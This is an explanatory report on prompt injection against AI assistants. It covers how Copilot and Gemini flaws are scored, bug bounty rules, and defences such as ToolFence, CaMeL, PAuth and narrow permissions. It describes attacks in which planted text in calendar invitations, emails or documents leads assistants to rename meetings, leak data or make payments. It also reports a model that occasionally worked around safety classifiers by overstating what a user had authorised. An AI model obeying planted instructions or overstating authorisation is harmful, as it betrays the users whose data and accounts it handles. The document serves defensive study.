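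Microsoft has published several other Copilot flaws under the same "command injection" wording. STAR Labs gives scores of 9.3 in *CVE-2025-59286 — Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2025), 7.5 in *CVE-2026-26136 — Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), and 5.3 in *CVE-2026-24299 — M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026). The last column below shows the scores recalculated after changing only the judgement about user interaction.

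| Flaw | User interaction | Other differences | Score | Score if interaction is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-59286 | None | Scope changed; high harm to confidentiality, low to integrity | 9.3 | 8.2 |
| CoSnitch | Required | High harm of every kind | 8.8 | 9.8 |
| CVE-2026-26136 | None | Harm to confidentiality only | 7.5 | 6.5 |
| CVE-2026-24299 | Required | Harm to confidentiality only; attack more complex | 5.3 | 5.9 |

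EchoLeak also scored 9.3. It needed no click, but it did nothing until the employee asked Copilot a question, so scorers must decide whether asking an ordinary question counts as user interaction. For a flaw with the vector of CVE-2025-59286, that decision changes the score by 1.1 points, enough to move the rating between high and critical. CVSS 4.0, released in 2023, suits these attacks better because it divides required interaction into passive and active. Microsoft's vectors for these flaws still use version 3.1.

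Other judgements about CoSnitch are open to argument. Microsoft's description mentions only the disclosure of information, and if loss of confidentiality were the only harm, the score would be 6.5. Counting some harm to integrity seems fair, because CoSnitch included planting false memories, but Varonis's demonstrations offer little support for rating the harm to availability as high. Copilot could also reach the user's Gmail and Google Drive, which Microsoft doesn't control, and if that counted as a change of scope, the score would be 9.6. The 8.8 score is Microsoft's alone, as the US National Vulnerability Database, which often adds its own assessment, still lists the record as awaiting analysis in OpenCVE's copy.

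The same score also applies to every user, although the damage depends on what each person has connected. Someone who uses Copilot with no connected apps has much less to lose than someone who has connected two mailboxes and a drive.

Severity and the likelihood of an attack are separate measures. STAR Labs also lists scores from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates the chance of someone exploiting a flaw within 30 days. The flaw rated 9.3 for severity had an EPSS score of 0.53%, and the one rated 5.3 had a score of 0.63%.

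### Rating the risk to Gemini's users

Nassi and colleagues adapted ISO/SAE 21434, a cybersecurity standard for cars, to estimate the risk to users from the invitation attacks on Gemini, including those with physical effects. Under the standard, an analyst identifies what needs protecting and how someone might attack it, rates the possible harm and the feasibility of the attack, and combines the two ratings into a risk level. The harm can be to safety, finances, operations or privacy.

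This suits a stranger opening someone's windows better than CVSS 3.1, which would count the open window as a loss of integrity, much like an altered calendar entry, and has no separate metric for the danger to the person inside.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high or critical. After accounting for Google's mitigations, they rated the risk very low to medium. The 73% is a share of the threats they selected, so it doesn't mean that 73% of attacks on Gemini would do serious harm. Assigning risk levels also takes judgement, and the researchers had said they wanted to shatter the belief that such attacks are impractical.

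The lower ratings depended on the mitigations continuing to work, but one mitigation soon failed when Yair found a way around Gemini's confirmations. A rating made after a patch covers only known attacks, so feasibility can rise again when someone finds a new one.

### What the reward programmes accept

Companies pay outside researchers to report flaws through bug bounty programmes, whose rules show what each company regards as a flaw. In March 2026, OpenAI introduced a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing programme for security vulnerabilities. The new programme accepts reports of serious risks of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". Staff from both programmes sort the reports and can move them from one to the other.

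OpenAI's bug bounty program for abuse and safety risks accepts harmful hijacks by planted text only if they can be reproduced at least 50% of the time. It also considers other harmful actions by OpenAI's agents, but the report must show "plausible and material harm". Ordinary jailbreaks don't qualify. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500, for consistently reproducible, high-severity problems reported with clear recommended fixes.

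A minimum success rate saves OpenAI from investigating every odd response that a model gives once, but it is hard to apply to attacks near the threshold. An attack with a true success rate of 50% would succeed fewer than five times in about 38% of ten-trial tests, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify how many trials a researcher should run.

The label also affects what a researcher has to show. OpenAI directs reports about access "beyond authorized permissions" to its security programme. A researcher who found the disabled-app flaw could report it as a hijack and try to show that the planted text works often enough. It might be easier to show that the host runs calls to disabled apps, because that would be reproducible every time and wouldn't depend on a document's wording.

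OpenAI had rejected Wang and colleagues' report on ChatGPT's apps under the security programme, and the new programme might not have helped them either. They had demonstrated a hotel search in the wrong city and a search the user had not requested, neither of which would easily count as material harm.

Google classifies AI flaws mainly by their outcome. In October 2025 it launched a separate reward programme for them, which initially paid most for "rogue actions", meaning attacks that change a victim's account or data with a clear effect on security, followed by leaks of sensitive data. Google excluded jailbreaks and other complaints about a model's output, and asked people to report those inside the product. If a planted document caused an assistant to send an email from the victim's account through a disabled app, Google would probably count the email as a rogue action and treat the document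 only as the means of attack.

### Whether susceptibility to injection is a bug

Security professionals disagree about whether a model's tendency to follow planted instructions is a bug or a consequence of its design that a patch can't remove.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre leans towards the design view. In the post where it called models "inherently confusable", it argued that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way that SQL injection can be. It advised organisations to reduce the likelihood of attacks and the damage they cause, and to consider whether a language model suits the task at all if they can't tolerate the remaining risk. OWASP takes a similar view in its 2026 list. According to Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, OWASP notes in its entry on prompt injection that there is no clean equivalent to the parameterised query, which keeps a visitor's text out of a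 database command. OWASP therefore advises developers to assume that injected text will eventually get past the model, and to limit what the model can do when that happens.

Others call prompt injection a vulnerability without qualification. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Prompt injection* does so, while giving much the same cause as the design camp, that instructions and data arrive together. MITRE makes a better argument for this position in its notes on AI weaknesses, which play down the difference between instructions and data because CWE is concerned with insecure behaviour, whether it comes from design, code, configuration or data. By this reasoning, a product that behaves insecurely has a weakness even if the cause is how language models work.

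MITRE is less convincing about the remedy. CWE-1427 rates cleaning user input as highly effective, although it also states that a model often has no way to tell which language is malicious. Removing dangerous characters works when a command language has a known set of them, but a request to forward an email can be malicious without containing any.

Judging the model and the product separately resolves much of the disagreement. The design camp is right about the model, since no developer has found a repair that stops every injection. But when a product lets a misled model take an unauthorised action, the product often has a fault that its maker can repair. For example, the flaw in Kiro arose with particular models, including DeepSeek v3.2 and GLM-5, but AWS fixed it in Kiro without waiting for the models' developers.

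A company that treats prompt injection as a matter of model behaviour may fail to fix a flaw it could repair. If it treats each attack as an ordinary bug, it may close the report without addressing the underlying danger. For example, OpenAI's fix for ShadowLeak stopped the reported attack, but ZombieAgent bypassed it within months.

In some cases, such as Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's forged payment approval, the maker still has nothing to repair. That failure did not come from a missing check in the host, so the company would have to change how it proves that a payment is approved, or stop letting the assistant make payments.

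## Defences and how well they work

Some defences against prompt injection are designed to keep planted text from fooling the model. Others limit what the assistant can do when an attack gets through, on the assumption that a few always will. ChatGPT uses both kinds.

### Making the model harder to fool

In adversarial training, a developer uses one model to write attacks and trains another to resist them while still finishing the user's task. OpenAI has an automated attacker called GPT-Red. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports that Astra withstood indirect injections in 99.79% of queries in the GPT-Red tests, up from 96.23%. The failure rate fell from about one query in 27 to one in 480. OpenAI has also retired an older injection test that used connectors, because recent models failed it too rarely for the results to be informative.

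OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach to both train and test Astra, so Astra may resist GPT-Red better than it would resist an attacker with new ideas. The security company Gray Swan ran a more independent test with 1,810 attacks selected from its own red-teaming arena, aimed at harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. With 15 attempts at each goal, an attacker had an estimated 8.5% chance of succeeding at least once against Astra, compared with 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

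Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. It describes the model as the company's most robust so far on an outside benchmark for indirect injection. Anthropic's injection tests cover the product as well as the model, including answers from the older Claude Opus 4.8, which may respond instead when a classifier blocks a request.

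According to the same card, Mythos 5.1 accepts claims of authorisation that it can't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did, and planted text often contains such claims. In Anthropic's internal use, the model also occasionally worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, and the model was trying to finish the user's task rather than pursue a goal of its own. This behaviour is still a reason not to rely on the model alone to judge what the user has allowed.

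A classifier is a separate model that checks incoming content for text that looks like an attack. Google added one to Gemini after the 2025 invitation attacks, but Miggo's calendar attack still got past Google's detection.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective attacks now look less like commands and more like scam emails that give a plausible business reason for each step. To catch one, a classifier has to recognise that the email is deceptive, often without the necessary context. OpenAI concludes that such classifiers don't usually catch fully developed attacks. Its example is a 2025 attack on ChatGPT that appears to be ShadowLeak. OpenAI says the attack succeeded 50% of the time in testing, whereas Radware reported that the final version of ShadowLeak worked every time.

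A filter can also do very well on one test and poorly on another. In *ToolFence*, Li, Cao and Xiao (2026) compared their own defence with earlier ones on several benchmarks. One, AgentDojo, gives an assistant simulated bank, Slack, travel and office accounts and plants instructions in what it reads. An attack succeeds if the accounts end up as the attacker wanted. With Alibaba's Qwen3-max as the assistant's model, a filter called PromptArmor (it shares its name with the security company) cut attack success from 21.2% to 0.8%. On AgentLAB, where attackers spread their text over several records and refine it in advance, the same filter cut attack success only from 76.3% to 60.3%.

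Defensive training can make a model less useful for ordinary tasks. With no attack present, Llama 3.3 70B completed 59.8% of AgentDojo tasks before such training, 50.2% after one training method and 48.1% after another. OpenAI says its training is meant to preserve legitimate work, but the card gives no comparable figure to show whether Astra became less useful.

### Why a small failure rate still matters

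An attacker whose first email fails can send another, and repeated attempts can make eventual success much more likely. VentureBeat reports figures from Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer through its graphical interface. A single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded at least once in 78.6% of cases without the extra safeguards and 57.1% with them.

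If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have done better still. The chance of at least one success in n attempts would be:

1 − (1 − 0.178)ⁿ

This reaches 86% after ten attempts, more than the attacker achieved in 200. The most likely explanation is that some scenarios were far harder than others, so repeating a hopeless attack added little. A calculation from a single average rate, like the earlier fifty-attempt example, can therefore overstate how likely repeated attempts are to succeed against one target.

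The results also depended on the setting. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. A company therefore can't use a coding test to judge how safe its mail assistant is.

An attacker can also target many people once each instead of one person many times. If 100,000 assistants read the same malicious email and 0.21% acted on it, the rate in OpenAI's GPT-Red tests, the attacker would have about 210 victims. The real number could be much higher or lower, since GPT-Red's attacks are not a sample of what criminals send. Sending email costs almost nothing, so an attack can be worth trying even against a very good model.

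### Planning for success by the attacker

OpenAI draws the same conclusion in its March 2026 article. It compares an AI agent to a customer service employee who can give refunds. Some customers will lie to get a refund, and the company doesn't expect its staff to spot every lie, so its software caps the refund each customer can receive and flags suspicious messages. A successful lie then costs the company only a little money. OpenAI recommends building the controls that a human employee would have in the agent's position.

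OpenAI uses source–sink analysis, an older method from security engineering, to find the dangerous places in a system. A source is a way for an attacker to influence the system, such as an email, and a sink is something harmful the system could then do, such as sending data to a stranger. An attacker needs both, so a defence at the sink still works when the attacker has fooled the model.

ChatGPT's main defence against leaking data is Safe Url, which checks whether information from the conversation is about to be sent to a third party. If so, ChatGPT either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission and has the agent try another way. OpenAI says this rarely happens because the model refuses first in most attacks the company knows of. OpenAI's article gives no figures for how many leaks Safe Url catches or how often it interrupts harmless work. The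 ZombieAgent attack is a reason for caution because it got around an earlier OpenAI restriction on what ChatGPT could put in web addresses.

Comparing the assistant to an employee seems to suggest the right remedy, but it may understate the risk. An email that fools one copy of a model has a good chance of fooling the others, whereas a lie that fools one employee may not fool a colleague. A cap for each customer doesn't limit the total loss if thousands of customers use the same trick, so the company needs an overall cap too.

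### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

Another approach is to have the assistant decide what to do before it reads anything an attacker could have written. CaMeL, a 2025 design, does this with two models:

1. A privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a plan, in the form of a small program.
2. A quarantined model reads the emails or documents and extracts whatever the plan needs.
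3. A special interpreter runs the plan. It keeps track of where each value came from and checks whether the value may go where the plan sends it.

For the meeting summary, the plan would be to fetch today's events and summarise them. The planted sentences in the fourth invitation could corrupt the summary, but they couldn't add a step that renames a meeting.

In Li and colleagues' tests with Qwen3-max, no AgentDojo attack succeeded against CaMeL, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 43.1%, and the average time per task rose from 6.3 to 81.7 seconds. Li and colleagues have a competing defence, and a model that writes better plans might show a smaller drop in completed tasks. But some loss is inherent in CaMeL's design. If a user asks the assistant to do what a colleague's email requests, the planner can't plan the steps until something has read the email.

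Fixing the steps also doesn't secure their details, so an attacker who can't add a payment may still be able to change who receives one. IPIGuard, another 2025 design, plans in advance which tools the assistant will use but doesn't reliably check the arguments of each call. It held attack success to 1.8% on AgentDojo, but 45.4% of attacks succeeded on AgentLAB.

### Turning a request into a set of allowed calls

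Task-scoped authorisation is meant to constrain both the steps an assistant takes and the details of those steps. It treats the user's request as the permission, works out which calls that request needs, and checks every call against them. Hossen's check on consent screens applies the same idea to one kind of action. ScopeGate, by contrast, checks calls only against the operator's policy.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses a weakness of OAuth scopes. A bank can ask whether an assistant may make transfers, but a scope can't express "a quarter of my credit card balance", because the amount is unknown until another company supplies the balance. The paper's system, PAuth, is meant to handle such requests. For example, a user with a Citi credit card and a Chase bank account could ask the assistant to pay a quarter of the card balance from the bank account if the balance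 is over $1,000.

1. The user signs the request, so that the assistant can't alter it, and the assistant's side sends it to the connected services.
2. Each service has its own language model translate the request into a short program. Ordinary software then extracts the rule for the calls that this service should expect.
3. The assistant asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns $1,200 in a signed record of the value and where it came from.
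4. The assistant asks Chase to make the payment and attaches Citi's record. Chase checks the signature and does the sum itself.

For a recipient r, an amount a and a balance b, Chase's rule is:

Accept(r, a) ⇔ b > 1000 ∧ r = Citi ∧ a = b / 4

If the set of allowed calls includes a $300 payment to Citi, Chase accepts that payment without asking the user. If planted text leads the assistant to request $301 or name a different payee, Chase asks the user about that exact payment. A call outside the set can therefore still go through, but the user has to answer a prompt first.

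Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most adapted from AgentDojo, and 634 unauthorised calls. PAuth stopped all 634 calls. It also let all 100 tasks run without prompting the user once the researchers had rewritten the vague ones. With the original wording, 71 tasks ran without prompting the user and the other 29 required a prompt.

One of the original tasks asked the assistant to invite a new colleague to Slack using details in a message from Bob. The rewritten version included the colleague's name, email address and channels. In everyday use, the assistant would have to read Bob's message, fill in those details and show the user the new request to sign. If an attacker had tampered with the message, the user would have to notice a wrong address. With PAuth, the user therefore has to read one request carefully at the start instead of answering a series of prompts. This is probably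 an improvement, since 44 of the 100 tasks needed at least three calls, but people may skim a request as readily as they skim a prompt.

The researchers also prepared the 634 calls themselves, for example by changing an amount or skipping a condition. These calls test whether PAuth enforces its rules, which it did in every case. It is harder to tell how often language models would misread everyday requests, because the tasks were mostly clear and complete. Sharma and colleagues argue that a misreading would usually block a legitimate call, because PAuth refuses anything without a matching rule.

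PAuth has drawbacks. Translating a request cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task on average, depending on the model, and each service pays separately. Every participating service also receives the text of the request, so a bank might learn about a doctor's appointment mentioned in the same sentence as a payment. The services also have to adopt PAuth, unless an organisation runs it on a proxy that holds the OAuth tokens, in which case the organisation has to trust the proxy.

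### ToolFence and the summary of the day's meetings

ToolFence runs on the assistant's side, so Google or Slack wouldn't have to change anything. The meeting summary would go through it roughly like this:

1. Before the assistant reads the calendar, an isolated language model receives the user's request and a vetted list of tools. It writes a permission to list events, with the date fixed as today. It writes no permission to change events.
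2. The assistant's model asks for today's events. A program with no language model in it compares the call with the permission and lets it run.
3. The four descriptions come back, including the sentences that ask for the afternoon meeting to have a new name. ToolFence treats them as data. They can supply a value that a permission calls for, but they can't create a permission.
4. The assistant's model follows the planted sentences and proposes to update the afternoon meeting. No permission covers this, so the call doesn't run.
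5. A second isolated model considers whether the user's request needs the proposed call. A summary doesn't require renaming anything, so the reviewer should refuse. The assistant learns of the refusal and can go on to write the summary.

The program in step 2 allows a call only if it passes four checks:

Allowed ⇔ StageOK ∧ ToolEffectOK ∧ BindOK ∧ (uses left > 0)

A tool call must come at the right stage of the task, and its arguments must come from the right source. The permission must cover the tool and what it does, and it must have a use left, so that nobody can repeat a payment that was approved only once.

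The check on arguments matters most when the attacker uses a tool that the task needs. If the user asks the assistant to pay the company named in a particular bill, the permission ties the recipient to that bill. ToolFence then rejects an account number from any other email, even if the tool and the amount are correct. When Li and colleagues removed this check in one test, the attack success rate rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

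The reviewer in step 5 keeps ToolFence from being too strict. For example, a user might ask the assistant to reply to an email with a file from a cloud drive, and the first set of permissions might not include searching for that file. Under attack, the assistant completed 44.3% of its tasks with the full ToolFence, 35.8% with the reviewer removed, and 40.1% with no defence. Removing the reviewer hardly changed the attack success rate.

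But the reviewer is also a language model, and AgentLAB's attackers could fool it. They spread their text over several records until a harmful step looked necessary for the job, and the reviewer sometimes granted overly broad permissions. The table compares ToolFence with the other defences, using Qwen3-max throughout.

| Defence | AgentDojo attacks that succeeded | AgentLAB attacks that succeeded | AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | Average time per task |
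|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.2% | 76.3% | 66.3% | 6.3 seconds |
| PromptArmor filter | 0.8% | 60.3% | 63.2% | 9.5 seconds |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 35.2% | 43.1% | 81.7 seconds |
| ToolFence | 0.0% | 29.4% | 64.3% | 10.3 seconds |

ToolFence improves on CaMeL mainly in speed and in tasks completed. On the harder attacks the two are fairly close, and neither is good enough to rely on alone. The undefended model failed a third of the ordinary tasks, so these results may not carry over to stronger assistants.

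### The same request under broad and narrow access

Most tests of authorisation run the model once with a defence and once without, but the model may behave differently the second time by chance. To avoid this problem, Hagverdiyev (2026), in *Compromise Is Not Consequence*, let a model read planted text and choose its next call, then submitted that same call under a broad permission and under narrow ones.

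The test used five small models, with between three and eight billion parameters, and 128 scenarios involving files, calendars, mail and payments. After reading the planted text, the models chose 2,054 calls outside the user's task. With a broad permission, 1,649 of these calls took effect, making up between 8.9% and 37.8% of valid decisions, depending on the model. None of the calls took effect with narrow permissions.

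That zero was close to inevitable, because Hagverdiyev had written the permissions himself and every harmful call was by definition outside them. His other findings are more useful. The narrow permissions didn't block any call that the task allowed. After a refusal, the models usually carried on safely, meaning that they made a permitted call or stopped calling tools. The rate ranged from 54% for Mistral 7B to 100% for Qwen3 4B. The main test didn't measure whether the user got a correct answer.

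The three studies therefore test different parts of the same idea.

| Study | Who works out the allowed calls | What happens to other calls | Test | Unauthorised calls or attacks that succeeded | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | A language model at each service | The service asks the user | 100 tasks and 634 prepared calls | None of 634 | 100 tasks ran without a prompt after rewording, 71 before |
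| Li and colleagues | An isolated language model on the assistant's side | A second model reviews a missing step | AgentDojo with Qwen3-max | 0.0%, from 21.2% | 64.3% of tasks completed, from 66.3% |
| Hagverdiyev | The researcher | The service refuses and the model tries again | 128 scenarios with five small models | None, from 1,649 calls | No permitted call refused; final answers not checked |

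Narrow permissions work when they are correct, as Hagverdiyev's results show most clearly. The hard part is producing correct permissions from a user's request in ordinary language. Sharma and colleagues have the user supply more detail, while ToolFence relies on another model to infer what is missing.

A developer can also write the permission policy in advance. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system that issues a signed permission for each approved call. In its banking example, a permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and works once. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded on the AgentDojo or InjecAgent benchmarks, and the assistant's task completion rate under attack stayed within 4.18 percentage points of the undefended rate. Developers would have to write and maintain a policy for every app, and a mistake in one could let an attack through.

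AgentCap also lowers an assistant's trust score by 30% after each refusal. The score starts at 0.8, so three refusals reduce it to about 0.27. AgentCap revokes all the assistant's permissions when the score falls below 0.3. This contains an assistant that has come under an attacker's influence, but it might also let a stranger who can't steal anything disable the assistant by provoking refusals.

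### What administrators can do

An organisation can set fixed limits on what an assistant may see and change, instead of deriving permissions from each request. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) tested a program that sits between the assistant and the company's data. Whoever is responsible for the data sets the maximum access, and the people who build an assistant can only narrow it. The program can refuse a call or remove records or fields from a reply before the model reads them. This filtering can prevent leaks that checks on outgoing calls miss, because the model never receives the removed data.

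The researchers work for Redpanda Data, which runs a version of the system in production. They tested a simplified version on imitations of two business tools, Jira and ServiceNow, in 3,621 trials with four models. They counted a failure if protected data reached the model or appeared exactly in its answer, or if a forbidden change went through. In the main comparison, the failure rate fell from 57.6% to 0.2%. The 57.6% is high partly because it counts trials in which the model only read protected data.

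The share of requests fulfilled also fell, from 79.1% to 60.9%. This drop overstates the loss of useful work, because an assistant without limits could fulfil a request by breaking the rules. When the researchers counted only useful work that respected the limits, the program improved the result by about 22 percentage points. However, in four trials the assistant still worked out a protected value it had never received, and in another the number of records left after filtering revealed some information.

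### What users can do

Users have fewer options, and the evidence for them varies.

**Choosing read-only access.** Hagverdiyev's experiment indirectly supports this defence, because a service that has granted only read permission will refuse a request to delete. But users can't always choose this option, for instance when they connect Google Calendar to ChatGPT. Read-only access also doesn't prevent leaks, as EchoLeak showed.

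**Requiring confirmation before changes.** Researchers have tested this more than the other measures. OpenAI gave its models workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusingly similar files, and measured how often they did something harmful, such as making an unauthorised payment. Instructing GPT-5.6 Sol when to stop and ask the user cut the rate from 18.8% to 8.0%. For Astra, the rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, and data leaks didn't fall at all. These instructions rely on the model to ask. A host that enforces confirmation is safer when the model has been misled, but it still depends on people reading what they approve. Confirmation also means more interruptions, unless something like ConLeash limits them to new kinds of action.

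**Limiting outgoing traffic** has had mixed results. OpenAI closed one kind of leak after ShadowLeak, but ZombieAgent reopened it. Where users or administrators can turn off web access for tasks that involve private data, it makes sense to do so, though the Rovo case shows why it is worth checking which tools the setting covers.

**Connecting fewer apps** is untested advice, but the reasoning behind it is strong. An invitation couldn't have made Gemini open anyone's windows if Gemini had no access to them. Connecting fewer apps also makes the assistant less useful, since people connect several in order to use them together.

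**Keeping and reading logs.** This is also mainly advice. A log lets an investigator compare each call with what the user asked for. Both AgentCap and Redpanda's system record their decisions. A log can't recall an email that has already been sent, and it helps only if someone reads it.

**Revoking access at the source** is the most dependable way to end it, because Google rejects a cancelled token regardless of how the model behaves. Revocation can be slow to take full effect, and it doesn't delete data that has already been copied. Commit-time authorisation would help with the delay, but users can't add it themselves.

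For most people, it seems sensible to start by disconnecting apps they don't use and revoking the permissions granted for them. This takes almost no effort and doesn't rely on anyone noticing an attack.

### If models can always be fooled

In May 2026, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argued that agents may always fall for some injections. Better training wouldn't help with the forged payment approval that led them to this conclusion.

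One reply is that the argument concerns how often the assistant makes mistakes, not how much each one costs. Suppose that a shop's assistant accepts a forged refund claim with probability p, and that separate software caps each refund at £50. The expected loss from a forged claim is then at most:

£50 × p

If p is 0.3, a forgery costs the shop at most £15 on average. Without the cap, a forged claim for £5,000 would cost it £1,500 on average. The cap leaves p unchanged, so the shop doesn't have to turn away more honest customers with small claims. The drawback is that customers with larger claims have to wait for a person.

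Hagverdiyev's results support the same reply, since narrow permissions stopped the harmful calls without making his models any harder to fool.

This reply has limits, because a permission derived from the user's request can be no more reliable than the request. In another test by Li and colleagues, ToolFence's checks let through five of 285 unauthorised calls. All five came from a task in which the user's own message gave the attacker's account number as that of a new landlord. The payment therefore matched the account the user had named. This case fits Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument, because only outside evidence, such as a call to the real landlord, could have shown whose account it was.

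Some harms also can't be limited by anything like a £50 cap. A shop can decide how much money it is willing to lose to fraud, but a patient's leaked medical history can't be made private again, even in part. An organisation has to decide whether an assistant that reads messages from strangers should have any access to information like that.
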